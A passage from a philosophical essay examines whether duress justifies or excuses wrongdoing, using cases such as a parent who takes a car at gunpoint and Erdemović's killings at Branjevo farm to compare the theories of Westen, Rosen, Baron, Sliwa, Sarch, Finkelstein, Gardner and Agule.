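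With this repair, the justification fails at much lower risks than adding up the harms would suggest. It covers the empty car, but it looks doubtful when there is a child on the back seat and a 5 per cent risk, because few of us think that parents must let their own children be exposed to that much risk for someone else's sake. Much smaller risks seem different. Agule, in *Distinctive Duress*, mentions a father who speeds to get his injured child to hospital. He puts other people's children in slight danger, but most of their parents would probably accept it. The drawback of the repair is that it relies on a view of what people owe each other, so the lesser-evil principle can no longer settle the matter just by comparing harms.

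### Should duress count as a justification?

Most legal theorists class duress as an excuse. According to *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*, they do so partly because we disapprove of the further wrong that the threatened person commits and do not want others to follow the example. Peter Westen and James Mangiafico rejected this classification in a 2003 article, calling the defence "a justification, not an excuse" in the title. In *Reflections on Joshua Dressler's Understanding Criminal Law*, Westen says a little more cautiously that duress is typically a justification.

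In a 2018 chapter, *Does Duress Justify or Excuse?*, Westen bases the case on family resemblance. The standard complete excuses include insanity, infancy and mistake. Each involves some defect in what a particular person can understand or control, and each excuses however horrific the act. Duress is different in both respects, and Westen thinks it is much more like self-defence and the choice of a lesser evil:

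- Competent people, under the pressure of a hard choice, harm others intentionally and without any mistake, to benefit themselves or those close to them.
- They have a defence only if the harm they do is in some way proportionate to the harm they face.
- The same defence is open to anybody who faces the same choice.

All this fits the driver of the empty car well. It also fits the calm teller, whom it would be odd to excuse on the same grounds as a small child. Bergelson (2018), in *Duress Is No Excuse*, goes further and would limit excuses to incapacity. If that is right, a threatened person who can still think clearly must either be justified or have no plea.

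We seem to excuse some people even when yielding was not the lesser evil. Helen Frowe describes a villain who will shoot a hostage unless the hostage kills an innocent third person. Hereth (2023), in *Moral Excuse to the Pacifist's Rescue*, quotes Frowe's verdict that we might excuse the hostage for giving in but would not say that the hostage acted permissibly. Dying is terrible, but we expect people to accept death rather than kill someone who has done nothing. Anyone who holds that duress can only justify, and never excuse, must either call this killing permissible or blame the hostage as much as a hired killer. Many legal systems refuse the duress defence in cases of murder, but one can support that rule and still blame the hostage less.

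Westen's second and third points do not rule out an excuse. Someone who would excuse the hostage for killing to save their own life, but not to save a finger, requires some proportion between the harms, but does not require the avoided harm to be greater. They can also apply the same standard to anyone else in the hostage's position. Huigens (2004) replied to Westen and Mangiafico in *Duress Is Not a Justification*, and the exchange has continued since.

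Katz has two more objections to the lesser-evil account. The law already has a defence for people who choose the lesser evil, so duress would be redundant if it were only that. Katz also thinks we let threatened people off because we feel sorry for them and forgive them, even if they happen to have done the right thing. The first objection is good evidence that the law of duress covers more than choosing the lesser evil. The second does not seem true of the empty car, because an owner who learns what happened may pity the parent but has nothing to forgive.

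Duress probably justifies yielding in some cases and excuses it in others, but the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart. *Excuse, justification and collapse* imagines that a mobster threatens to slash your face unless you commit perjury. The lie is a certain wrong and the slashing only a risk, and you could have gone to the police, so a legislature might reasonably say that you acted wrongly but have an excuse. But a legislature sympathetic enough to excuse you could instead permit people to lie in court when they face a credible threat that many of us would not resist. One could rewrite any excuse as a narrow justification in the same way.

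The paper finds no decisive way to prevent this in morality without taking a stand on what makes acts wrong. It does offer a solution for criminal law. A legislature may give weight to institutional considerations in deciding what to prohibit, but it may be unfair to expect a frightened witness to give them the same weight. In the hostage's case, taking such a stand seems less of a problem. However narrowly we describe the killing, the person who dies has a complaint against the hostage, and anyone who claims the killing was permissible would have to explain that complaint away.

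### Extra weight for one's own

The calculations so far have counted everybody equally, but parents do not do this, and neither does the law of duress. As Katz describes the law, a threat generally has to be against the defendant or a member of the defendant's family, and a threat to a close friend's daughter is probably not enough. A pure lesser-evil rule would give the friend's daughter the same weight as the defendant's own.

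Some philosophers therefore hold that people may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them. They call this permission agent-relative, because what it permits depends on whose child is in danger. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler proposed that we may multiply our own interests by some factor before comparing them with everyone else's. If that factor, *m*, also applies to our children's interests, the driver may yield when *m* × (*p* − *q*) is greater than the harm to others.

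No single value of *m* lets a parent save their own child over two others but forbids them to kill a stranger for the gunman. Most people think that a parent may save their own child from drowning even if this means leaving two other children to drown, so *m* must be at least 2. But then the parent may also kill the stranger, because 2 × 0.75 is 1.5 and the stranger counts for only 1. To forbid that killing, *m* would have to be no more than about 1.33. Shelly Kagan similarly objected to Scheffler that a permission to favour oneself would also be a permission to harm others for one's own benefit.

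The natural response is to allow much more partiality in deciding whom to help than in deciding whom to harm. This seems correct. It could permit a parent to expose strangers to slightly more danger than an impartial weighing of harms would, but it does not permit Frowe's hostage to kill.

Partiality has limits even when nobody's life is at stake. Agule describes Abra, who submits fraudulent papers to get her children to the front of a long queue for visas to a richer country. She deliberates for several weeks and makes a list of pros and cons. Agule thinks she acts wrongly, because the other families in the queue want the same things for their children, and notes that there are many of them to set against any extra weight her own children have. Agule says in her favour that her mistake comes from the special attention to her children that makes her a good mother. This is a reason to think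 better of her, but it does not make the fraud permissible.

A 1999 dissertation with the same title as Frankfurt's essay, *Coercion and moral responsibility*, combines justification and excuse in another way. Victims must first justify their decision to comply. If they can, they are excused for the acts themselves, because they are only carrying out the coercer's plan. But the dissertation allows this justification only where the victim would otherwise immediately and permanently lose the ability to live as an autonomous being. Losing a child, as the parent in (b) would, is not obviously the same thing, so the account may leave out one of the clearest cases.

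### The owner at the window

Suppose the car's owner looks out of the window and sees the driver at the wheel. *Excuse, justification and collapse* describes a common legal view that other people may help someone whose act is justified and may not use force to prevent the act. If the person has only an excuse, others may use force to prevent the offence and may not help.

Both rules make sense in clear cases. If the parent may take the empty car, an owner who knows about the gunman should not drag the parent out of it, and a neighbour who knows may smash the window to help. But a friend who passes Frowe's hostage a better weapon is not under threat, so the friend does not share the hostage's excuse and is helping to kill an innocent person. An agent-relative permission would fall between the two, since the neighbour has no special reason to put this parent's child ahead of anybody else's.

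Chin (2009), in *Unjustified*, argues that courts can manage without the distinction. Either plea ends the prosecution if it succeeds. An acquittal does not show that the defendant behaved well, because the jury may only have had a reasonable doubt. Under modern codes, a helper's liability depends on what the helper did and believed. If the neighbour reasonably believes that the parent is acting lawfully, the neighbour's guilt should not depend on whether the parent is in fact a thief who lied.

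This is persuasive about trials. It also explains why we would not blame an owner who doesn't know about the gunman and pulls the driver out of the car. But people who know about the threat still have to decide whether to help, stand aside or interfere, and they can't decide without some view on whether the driver may take the car.

### Fighting back

Suppose the driver, on the gunman's orders, is about to run over a stranger who has a rifle. Most people would say the stranger may shoot the driver if there is no other way to survive. Yet the driver may be no more to blame than the stranger.

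Jeff McMahan, who writes on killing in self-defence and war, distinguishes responsibility from culpability. In a passage that Hereth quotes, he observes that when we call duress irresistible we rarely mean it literally, because some people would resist. There is therefore a basis for holding the person who gives in responsible, but "the standard of responsibility is not the standard of culpability". On McMahan's wider theory, a person who is responsible for an unjustified threat to someone's life can be liable to defensive force even if they are not to blame, which means that the force does not wrong them. The stranger may therefore shoot the driver without first deciding whether the driver has an excuse.

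Hereth defines a moral excuse differently, so that an excused person is neither to blame nor liable. Hereth, a pacifist, uses duress to challenge self-defence itself. Suppose a villain holds a gun to your head and says he will kill you unless you kill him. Nearly everyone thinks you may shoot him. Hereth replies that duress would excuse you just as it would excuse Frowe's hostage, who faces the same threat, so the absence of blame does not show that the killing was permissible. The obvious objection is that the villain has made himself liable by attacking you, whereas the hostage's target has done nothing. Hereth thinks this assumes what is in dispute.

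Hereth is right that being blameless for an act does not prove the act was permissible. But, as Draper says in a remark Hereth quotes, we would also not condemn a passer-by who shoots the villain to save you. Duress cannot explain this so easily, because nobody has threatened the passer-by. The more natural explanation is that the villain is a legitimate target.

The coerced driver's blamelessness still seems to matter. If a stranger could save themselves by jumping into a ditch and breaking an ankle, perhaps they should do that rather than shoot a driver whose child is being held at gunpoint. It would be harder to ask this of the stranger if the driver were a hired killer.

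The stranger may presumably shoot the driver even if the gunman holds two children, although killing the stranger would then save more lives than it takes. If others may not resist a justified act, this is another reason to doubt that the number of lives saved justified the killing. The alternative is that people may sometimes fight off an attacker who is acting permissibly.

### What the driver still owes

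A driver who has done nothing wrong may still have to pay for the car. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. The same reasoning applies to (b). The car's owner may have had to give up the use of the car to save a child, but that does not mean the owner should bear the whole cost of saving the child. The gunman should pay first. If he has vanished or has no money, either the driver or the car's owner must bear the loss. Both are innocent, but it seems fairer for the driver to bear it because the driver's child was saved.

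The driver also owes the owner an explanation. Bagnoli (2018) argues in *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress* that people who yield to threats keep moral responsibility for what they do. Unlike physical force, a threat works only if the victim considers it and decides to act on it. In Bagnoli's view, the coercer and the victim must therefore recognise each other as rational agents, and the coercer wrongs the victim in the victim's own exercise of the power to deliberate.

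A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Ceva and Bagnoli (2021), in *Individual Responsibility under Systemic Corruption*, give the example of Mary, who is leaving a newspaper office with her infant daughter when gunmen at the door threaten to kill the child unless she lets them in. She lets them in, knowing that they will probably murder some of her colleagues. Ceva and Bagnoli hold that Mary chose deliberately and for strong reasons, that she is responsible for her choice, and that it would be appropriate for her to feel guilty. Her reasons do not make what she did permissible, but Ceva and Bagnoli think we should respond with something like compassion instead of blame, because all her options were wrong.

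The last step is questionable. If Mary had refused to open the door, the gunmen would have killed her daughter, but it is not clear that refusing to let murderers in would have wronged the child. If refusing was permissible, Mary had a way to avoid doing wrong, though a dreadful one, and something else must explain why we do not blame her.

Ceva and Bagnoli contrast Mary with Professor Desert, who sits on a research grant committee. Colleagues hint that she will lose her seat unless she backs a weak proposal from a well-connected applicant, and she gives in to protect the academic standing she has built her life on. They hold her responsible and blameworthy because she used for personal reasons a power she held to promote good research. Her office surely makes some difference, but the size of the threat seems to make more. If the colleagues had threatened her child instead, few people would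 blame her for the vote, even though her office would be the same.

Mary's feelings do not depend on her being to blame. In his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a person feels about harm they have caused. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers can regret the death too, but the driver's regret is different because he did it, and he may want to make amends. People will rightly try to console him, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted the consolation too readily.

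How much of this is appropriate depends on the case. The parent who takes an empty car can apologise for the trouble and return it, and need not feel troubled afterwards. Someone who kills a stranger for the gunman should feel something much closer to guilt, and the stranger's family may reasonably want an apology that admits a wrong. Bagnoli (2023), in *Responsibility and Coercion*, allows that coercion can sometimes block blame while making forgiveness appropriate. That fits the killing better than the car. Self-defence is more disputed. Hereth thinks it is rational to feel agent-regret after killing a villain who attacked you, and reports that McMahan has denied this.

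### The gunman's share

Bagnoli insists that holding the victim responsible does not make the coercer's wrong less serious. This must be right, because blame is not a fixed quantity divided between the driver and the gunman. The gunman is to blame for terrorising the driver and for the loss of the car, and would be just as much to blame for the loss even if the driver had also wanted to steal the car.

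Stephen White has suggested a further wrong. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, someone who makes a conditional threat makes the victim responsible for whether the threat is carried out. In (b), the driver becomes responsible for keeping the gunman from shooting a child, although the gunman already had a duty not to shoot children. White thinks this burden can be unfair even if the threatener has a right to do what they threaten, as in some cases of blackmail.

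But the burden has limits. If the driver refuses and the child dies, the gunman, not the driver, has killed the child. *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands* similarly argues that the law should generally protect people from liability for defying criminals, even if their defiance puts third parties at greater risk. The sums permit too much partly because they count a death that the gunman causes after a refusal the same as a death that the driver causes by yielding.

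One legal argument for treating threats differently from natural dangers also relies on the threatener's guilt. Katz imagines an escaped prisoner who forces a motorist at gunpoint to speed down a mountain road, where a drunk is lying in the way. The motorist may well have a defence of duress for running over the drunk. If instead the brakes have failed and the only alternative is to swerve into an abyss, the motorist almost certainly has no such defence, although the choice is again between the drunk's life and their own. The Model Penal Code's drafters explained that in the first case the state can still prosecute the threatener if the motorist is excused, while in the second it would have nobody to prosecute. Katz reports the obvious reply that the only relevant question is whether the motorist deserves punishment. The prisoner's guilt gives the drunk's family someone else to blame, but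 it can't excuse the motorist, who made the same choice in both cases.

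## What the act shows about the person's concern for others and character

Many philosophers think that blame is a response to ill will or indifference, and that an act done under threat often shows neither. They use the term "quality of will" for the regard or disregard for others that a person's act expresses. The motorist on the mountain road bears the drunk no ill will, whether a gun or failed brakes left no other way to stay alive. The car's owner can resent the profiteer for treating other people's things as there for the taking, but has no such complaint about the parent.

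### Strawson's two groups of pleas

Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), starts from how much we care about the attitudes behind what people do to us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes". They go with a demand that people show us some goodwill or regard, and what we demand depends on whether they are friends, colleagues or strangers.

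Strawson sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. The first includes "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". If we accept one of these, we still see the person as a responsible agent, but we see the injury as consistent with the goodwill we demand. The second group consists of exemptions, such as "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", which change how we see the person, so that resentment seems out of place altogether. This group has a minor branch for pleas such as "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently", and the panicking teller's plea may belong there. But someone who says "They left me no alternative" is making a plea of the first kind, and is not asking to be exempted as a child would be.

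Strawson admits that pleas within the first group differ a good deal. A person who was pushed merely lost their balance, whereas a person with no alternative hurts someone reluctantly, for "reasons which acceptably override his reluctance". This fits the parent who takes the empty car, but it sounds like a justification. It is less clear what Strawson would say about someone whose reasons are not quite good enough. In a footnote, he concedes that a person can have a good plea without having had exactly the attitudes we demand, as long as they had none of those we forbid. So there is some room between ideal regard for others and real disregard, and many people who give in to threats may fall there.

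Earlier in the lecture, Strawson lists conditions that compatibilists commonly say remove blame. They include compulsion by another person and situations in which any other choice "would be too much to expect of any man". The second condition does not mention goodwill. Perhaps we first judge how much to expect of people, and only then decide whether their goodwill was adequate.

### Choosing one thing rather than another

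R. Jay Wallace developed Strawson's first group into a theory of excuses in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He holds that moral obligations govern choices, because moral reasons can affect what our bodies do only through what we choose. Someone who is shoved into a vase has made no choice, so they have violated no obligation. Someone who knocks it over by accident has made a choice, but not the choice to break it. A person under duress does choose the harmful act, but chooses it over an alternative, or "x-rather-than-y" in the phrase Sliwa quotes in *The Power of Excuses*. The driver in (b) chose to take a car rather than lose a child. For Wallace, whether the driver has an excuse depends on whether our obligations forbid this more specific choice.

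Sliwa objects that Wallace's account turns duress into a justification. Suppose a villain will kill your child unless you compliment his hideous sweater. Lying to save the child is plainly permissible, so you need no excuse. Now suppose the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, which sends an innocent person to prison. The interrogation is distressing but not violent, and what the police threaten is serious but not as bad as years in prison. The witness ought not to give in, yet the intimidation may still be an excuse. Wallace's account rules out this verdict. On his account, the witness has no excuse if our obligations forbid lying under this threat, and did nothing wrong if they permit it. In the second case, it is hard to see what we could say to the person who went to prison.

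Sliwa also doubts that obligations are mainly about choices. When people create obligations by promising, they promise to do things. If your partner promised only to *choose* to pick up the child from nursery, you would want to know whether they also promised to pick up the child.

### The soldier at Branjevo farm

A case in which someone wrongly gave in to a threat while in control of themselves would show whether duress can be more than a justification. On 16 July 1995, Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old low-ranking soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, shot some seventy unarmed men and boys at the Branjevo farm in Bosnia, according to *Reconciling Mass Atrocity and the Criminal Law*. They were Muslims from Srebrenica. Erdemović testified that he had not known the mission's purpose when he received his orders, and that he refused at once to take part. He was told that he would die on the spot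 unless he did. He had seen a member of his unit order the death of another soldier who refused. He pleaded duress, but in *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997) the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) rejected it as a complete defence.

Rosen and Baron, in *Symposium III* (2014), disagree about what could excuse a soldier in this position. Rosen's argument has these steps:

1. The soldier's act was impermissible.
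2. He chose it freely, and no temporary incapacity clearly excuses him.
3. An act is blameworthy only if it shows insufficient concern for the people it affects.
4. A thoroughly decent person, who cares enough about morality and the values behind it, will not always be moved to do what they know they ought to do.
5. So a person can freely do wrong without showing insufficient concern, and someone who kills under threat of death may be such a person.
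6. If so, the soldier is not to blame.

Rosen's first step assumes that Erdemović's killings were wrong even if the other soldiers would have shot the same prisoners anyway, and most people would agree. One could dispute this, because his refusal would then have saved nobody and added his own death. A simple comparison of harms would therefore permit the killings.

The fourth step is more original, and Rosen calls it potentially controversial. A person may care enough about the prisoners and still comply with the threat, because caring enough may not mean caring so much that nothing could outweigh it. Someone who has agreed to testify against a violent gang may stay at home on the morning of the trial, knowing that they ought to go. We would not have to conclude that they are indifferent to the gang's victims. As Agule summarises the argument, we require basic decency of one another, not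 a perfect commitment to morality.

However, the fact that decent people sometimes fail does not show that they could fail as Erdemović did. A decent person may miss the trial, but would not shoot prisoners for a promotion. Rosen needs a reason to think that shooting seventy people to stay alive is more like missing the trial than like shooting prisoners for a promotion. The obvious reason is that accepting death is a great deal to ask of anyone, but this concerns what we may demand of people, not how much Erdemović cared.

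The number of victims is also a problem. Perhaps a decent person could shoot one prisoner under such a threat, but it is harder to believe that they could go on to shoot a seventieth. What the soldier stood to lose by refusing was the same each time. If more deaths eventually make the act inexcusable, that loss cannot be the only thing that matters.

### Blame without ill will

Baron, in *Culpability, Excuse, and the 'Ill Will' Condition* (2014), agrees that involuntariness cannot explain the excuse, because the people Rosen has in mind know exactly what they are doing and decide with a clear head. But she devotes much of the paper to attacking Rosen's third step, which Rosen considers relatively uncontroversial. If people can be to blame for acts that show no lack of concern, then proving that the soldier cared enough would not clear him.

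Agule, who cites Baron's doubts, thinks that ill-will accounts have trouble with negligence and with wrongs that are out of character. A devoted grandfather forgets to latch the garden gate, and his grandchild wanders into the road. We may well blame him, although he would have given his life for the child. If "insufficient concern" covers every lapse we might blame someone for, Rosen's third step becomes true by definition and no longer explains anything. That is the risk in saying that the grandfather's forgetting proves he did not care enough at that moment.

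Rosen could make the weaker claim that *intentional* wrongs are blameworthy only if they show insufficient concern. The argument would still work, because the soldier's act was intentional, but cases of forgetting would need a separate explanation. This seems reasonable, though it makes the theory less unified than it first appeared.

In Kelly's example, an inmate brutalises another to avoid looking weak. This case raises the opposite difficulty, because the inmate shows disregard but still seems less to blame. A quality-of-will theorist can say that he shows *less* disregard, just as someone who snaps at you because they are in physical pain shows less than someone who snaps at you out of jealousy. That may explain why we blame the inmate less, but it would not explain a complete excuse, because some disregard remains.

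Baron also rejects Rosen's way of distinguishing justifications from excuses. For Baron, a justification requires only a reasonable belief, even if it is false. So a driver threatened with a replica gun that anyone would have thought real could be justified in taking the car, and would not need an excuse for the mistake. This would change how we classify many ordinary cases of duress, but not Erdemović's, because he was not mistaken about the threat.

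### Intentions that a threat defeats

Sliwa's own theory concerns what the person intended at the moment of acting. An intention, unlike a desire, controls what we do unless we revise it. You can go for a run while wanting to be at your desk, but not while intending to be at your desk right now. So when a student cheats in an exam, we can normally infer that she did not intend to be honest. In Sliwa's view, an excuse blocks this inference by tracing the wrong to something else, such as a reasonable mistake, clumsiness or a loss of self-control.

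Duress belongs with loss of self-control rather than weakness of will. The witness may still intend to tell the truth, but fear and exhaustion stop that intention from controlling what they do. A weak-willed person gives up the intention. Sliwa borrows an example from J. L. Austin, who takes two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there is one for each diner. People often give in to temptation like this "with calm and even with finesse". To tell the two apart, Richard Holton and Stephen Shute suggest looking for signs that the person was still protecting their own interests, such as a killer putting on gloves before picking up the hammer, which show that the person had not lost self-control.

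This theory explains the panicking teller well. It also explains why we are often more sceptical of a man who "lost it" in a bar fight, since he may have helped start the fight, whereas people under duress have usually had no say in their situation. But the theory implies that anyone who yields deliberately has no excuse, and Sliwa accepts this. If someone threatens to harm your child unless you steal a wallet, and you calmly weigh the risks and steal it, the threat does not excuse you, though the theft may well be justified.

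This is a good answer in the wallet case, but it doesn't excuse a soldier who kills wrongly with a clear head. Sliwa does excuse people in moral dilemmas, where they will do wrong whatever they choose, and this may excuse the newspaper employee who opened the door to gunmen to save her daughter. It does not excuse Erdemović, because letting himself be shot would not have wronged anyone.

### Less than full weight

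In *Excuse, justification and collapse*, Sarch understands culpability as insufficient regard for others. One way to measure it is by the smallest mistake in weighing the reasons that would lead an otherwise law-abiding person to do the same thing. If *C* is the proper weight of the reasons against the act and *P* the proper weight of the reasons for it, that mistake is just over *C* − *P*. The weights below are invented, with killing someone set as twice as bad as losing one's own life.

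| Act | Reasons for (*P*) | Reasons against (*C*) | Smallest mistake (about *C* − *P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a car for profit | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Stealing a car to save one's child | 100 | 10 | None |
| Lying in court to avoid a slashed face | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Killing a stranger for money | 1 | 200 | 199 |
| Killing a stranger to avoid being killed | 100 | 200 | 100 |

On these figures, the threatened killer shows about half as much disregard for others as the hired killer, but about eleven times as much as the car thief. The threat reduces his blame a good deal but doesn't remove it. Many people would accept the comparison with the hired killer but reject the one with the car thief, because they would much rather have the threatened killer as a neighbour than the thief.

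Sarch's account of excuses allows a greater reduction. On this account, an excuse makes it no longer fair and humane to expect the person to give full weight to the reasons against the wrong, especially given weaknesses or pressures that deserve sympathy. Suppose it is fair to expect someone facing death to give those reasons a weight of only 150. The remaining mistake is then about 50. If the fair figure is 100, no mistake remains and the excuse is complete. The act is still wrong, because its wrongness depends on the full weight of 200.

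This separates wrongness from blame, which Wallace's account could not do. It also covers impaired people, from whom it is unfair to expect as much as from others. The drawback is that the new figure determines the verdict, and we can set that figure only by judging what is fair and humane to expect. Sarch acknowledges this and classes the account as one based on normative expectations.

### Traits we want people to have

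A different tradition, which goes back to Hume, bases excuses on the person's character. Sliwa quotes Richard Brandt's version, in which a person has an excuse for a wrong act if it does not show "some defect of character". George Fletcher gives the example of a bank teller who opens the safe and hands the money to a stranger. We would normally infer that the teller is dishonest, but not if the stranger has a gun. Sliwa replies that the wrongdoer's usual character is irrelevant. If a friend betrays your secret, the fact that they are generally discreet does not excuse them.

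Finkelstein's *Duress* (1995) reverses Fletcher's account. Courts normally punish bad acts without asking whether the offender is a good person. Duress is an exception, in which a favourable judgement of the person's character replaces the unfavourable judgement of the act. The parent takes the car out of love for the child, and someone who robs a bank to avoid being shot acts from a wish to stay alive. We want people to have such attachments and to look after themselves, but people with these dispositions will not be able to set them aside on the rare occasions when doing so would be better for everyone.

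Finkelstein supports this with a reading of Aristotle. On this reading, praise and blame form character, because people repeat what others praise and develop the corresponding traits. A bad act normally calls for blame, to stop it becoming a habit. But if the act comes from a settled good disposition, it will not corrupt the person, so blame is not needed to correct them.

One attraction of the theory is that it can excuse people who act deliberately. Finkelstein distinguishes responsibility for an act, which requires only doing it for a reason, from moral blame, which depends on what the reason was. The theory also explains why it matters in law whose life is in danger. One section of the German criminal code justifies acts that protect the weightier interest, whoever it belongs to. Another excuses people who break the law to avert a danger to their own life, limb or liberty, or to that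 of a relative or someone close to them. The excuse does not apply if the person "should be expected to cope with the danger", as a firefighter might be.

The theory has more trouble explaining why good traits do not excuse other wrongs. The student may have cheated to spare her parents disappointment, and a friend may supply a false alibi out of loyalty. Sliwa uses both examples against another character-based account and thinks that neither person has an excuse. Yet love for one's parents is as good a trait as love for one's children. Finkelstein can reply that the excuse applies only when very strong interests, such as life and bodily safety, are at stake. This gives the right verdicts, but it distinguishes the parent in (b) from the student by the gravity of the threat rather than the quality of their characters.

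### Fear that meets a standard

In *The Gist of Excuses*, Gardner judges acts by standards of character such as courage, honesty and carefulness. In English law, theft requires acting dishonestly, but a thief need not be a dishonest person, since an honest person may act dishonestly once. In the same way, a court can ask whether someone under threat acted with enough courage without asking whether they are generally brave. This avoids the problem of the usually discreet friend who acted indiscreetly this time.

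As Sliwa presents Gardner's view, people have an excuse for an unjustified act when the beliefs or emotions they act on are justified. A parent has good reason to be afraid for the child, while someone terrified of a pat on the back usually has no good reason for that fear. Sliwa objects that tiredness and hunger can also excuse people, and that nobody is tired for good or bad reasons. This objection counts against Gardner's view as a general theory of excuses, but it counts for less in cases of duress, because we can sensibly call fear reasonable or unreasonable.

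Gardner also thought that an excuse can preserve self-respect. According to *Excuses and Responsibility* (2008), a report on one of his talks, he argued that people who offer excuses are partly claiming to be responsible agents. Someone who pleads insanity gives up that claim, and many defendants find doing so shameful. The calm teller might well rather be told that any sensible person would have given up the code than that she was out of her mind.

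Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum gave this approach a broader basis in their 1996 article "Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law". As Kahan recalls in *Perplexed–once more–by “emotions in criminal law,” Part 2*, they found two competing views of emotion in the law. On the mechanistic view, emotions are thoughtless surges that excuse people to the extent that they take away control. On the evaluative view, emotions express judgements about what matters, so we can ask whether those judgements were good. The evaluative view underlies Berger's criticism of the Canadian courts for considering only how strong a fear is.

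A fitting fear may still be a poor excuse. If Morse's gunslinger threatens only your arm, your fear may be fitting, and the fault lies in letting it lead you to kill. An evaluative account therefore has to judge both whether an emotion is fitting and how much harm it can excuse.

### Good parents in the wrong

Agule starts from the fact that nobody can attend equally to everything that matters. A good friend notices your pain before others do and is more strongly moved to act on it. Since attention and willpower are limited, this makes the friend slower to respond to other things. This usually does no harm. But sometimes the consideration that a good person misses, underrates or fails to act on is decisive, and the person does wrong because of a trait that we want people to have.

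After Abra's visa fraud, Agule's second example is Absalom, a good father and former amateur boxer. Absalom is waiting for his young son to come home when he sees an older teenager threaten the boy and demand his bag. He rushes out and punches the teenager several times. Opening the door would probably have been enough to stop the teenager, and a shove certainly would have been. Absalom is so alert to the danger to his son that he fails to respond to how much he is hurting someone else's child.

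Absalom has no ordinary justification, because he used far too much force. Agule thinks he has no ordinary excuse either, because his capacities were working normally and it would be condescending to tell him that defending his son was not really his own doing. Agule instead proposes a defence of "distinctive duress", on which his act resembles a justified one because it came from a good moral psychology working as it should, and an excused one because he could not reasonably be expected to respond to the reasons against it. Rosen asks us to tolerate a shortcoming in people who are good enough, whereas Agule traces the mistake to something that makes them good.

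This works best when there is little time to think. Suppose the parent in (b) drives away without noticing the stranger's child asleep on the back seat. Most people would understand how terror for one child could make a parent overlook another, and would not think that the parent cared little about children. It works less well for Abra, whose weeks of deliberation gave her time to think of the other families in the queue. Nobody had threatened her either. Agule is willing to extend the moral defence beyond threats, but it may then also cover parents who bribe a university to admit their children, since they too are unusually sensitive to their children's interests.

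### The gang member and the coward

Two further cases separate these theories more clearly. In one, a gang member beats a shopkeeper because his closest friend, who runs the gang, asks him to. He acts only from loyalty, without being threatened. In the other, somebody threatens to break a coward's finger unless he lies in court, and the lie sends an innocent man to prison for ten years. The coward stays in control of himself. He feels sorry for the man and wishes him well, but he cannot face the pain.

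Hardly anyone would excuse either of them completely. The table applies each theory to the two cases. The verdicts follow from what the theories require, but the theories' defenders have not given these verdicts themselves.

| Theory | Loyal gang member | Coward |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen | To blame if a decent person would have refused the friend | To blame if a decent person would have risked the finger |
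| Sliwa | To blame, since he kept control | To blame, though perhaps not if he had snapped |
| Sarch | To blame if it was fair to expect him to give the shopkeeper's interests more weight | To blame if it was fair to expect him to give the prisoner's interests more weight |
| Finkelstein | To blame, provided that loyalty does not excuse a beating | To blame, provided that a finger is not a strong enough interest |
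| Gardner | To blame if his loyalty fell short of the proper standard | To blame, since he showed too little courage |
| Agule | To blame unless this kind of loyalty belongs to a good moral psychology | To blame unless this kind of fear does |

The gang member's case is easier for theories about quality of will. He has nothing against the shopkeeper, but he shows disregard by treating the shopkeeper's safety as less important than a favour. Theories about character have more trouble with him, because loyalty to friends is one of the traits that are supposed to excuse. Their defenders could deny that loyalty to criminals is a virtue, but he might be loyal to this friend just as other people are to theirs, and drive him to hospital at four in the morning. His loyalty is faulty because it has no proper limits, and we can only say where those limits lie by deciding what is owed to people like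 the shopkeeper.

If a rival gang will kill the friend unless the gang member beats the shopkeeper, his plea of duress becomes much stronger, although his loyalty is the same. Finkelstein would still be cautious, because people who join criminal groups partly "assume the risk" of such demands and we doubt that crime is repugnant to them. That doubt may be justified for many gang members. But if this one had never hurt anybody before and hated beating the shopkeeper, it would be unfounded, and only his earlier decision to join would count against him.

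The coward is a harder case for quality-of-will accounts. He may care about strangers as much as most people do but dread pain much more. If so, his concern for the prisoner is normal, and calling it insufficient must mean that it was too weak to outweigh a broken finger when ten years of a man's life were at stake. Kelly's account of blame describes him better. Kelly thinks blame points to a person's moral unreliability and attributes it to something lasting in them. The victim has learned that the coward will sacrifice others to avoid a fairly small harm to himself, and can reasonably trust him less, whatever the coward feels about it.

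Character theories can treat giving in to a minor threat as a sign of cowardice. But they also treat self-preservation as praiseworthy in someone who robs a bank to avoid being shot, so they need a way to draw the line between prudence and cowardice. The threat of a broken finger clearly doesn't excuse a lie that would send an innocent man to prison. The threat of losing a hand is less clear, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether it excuses the lie without asking how much a person must be willing to suffer to keep the man out of prison.

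### How much regard is enough

Nearly all these theories therefore depend on a judgement about how much we may demand of people. Rosen needs this judgement to decide what counts as caring enough, and Finkelstein needs it to decide which interests are strong enough to protect. Gardner builds it into the standard of courage. Sliwa largely avoids it, but only by denying an excuse to anyone who deliberately does wrong under threat, unless they face a dilemma.

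A critic could conclude that appealing to concern and character adds nothing. On this view, the parent is not to blame because letting the child die was too much to ask, and saying that the parent showed adequate concern for the car's owner only repeats this. This is a fair complaint about versions that define "adequate concern" as whatever concern is compatible with having an excuse, since concern defined that way cannot explain the excuse.

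The person's attitude also matters in its own right. Suppose a second soldier at Branjevo hated the prisoners and shot them gladly. He knew that his commander would kill him if he refused, just as Erdemović would have been killed, but he never gave it a thought. The two soldiers clearly don't have the same excuse, so the consequences of refusing can't be all that matters. Conversely, if a parent gives in to someone with a convincing replica gun, no harm would have followed from refusing, yet the parent seems as free of blame as one who faces a real gun.

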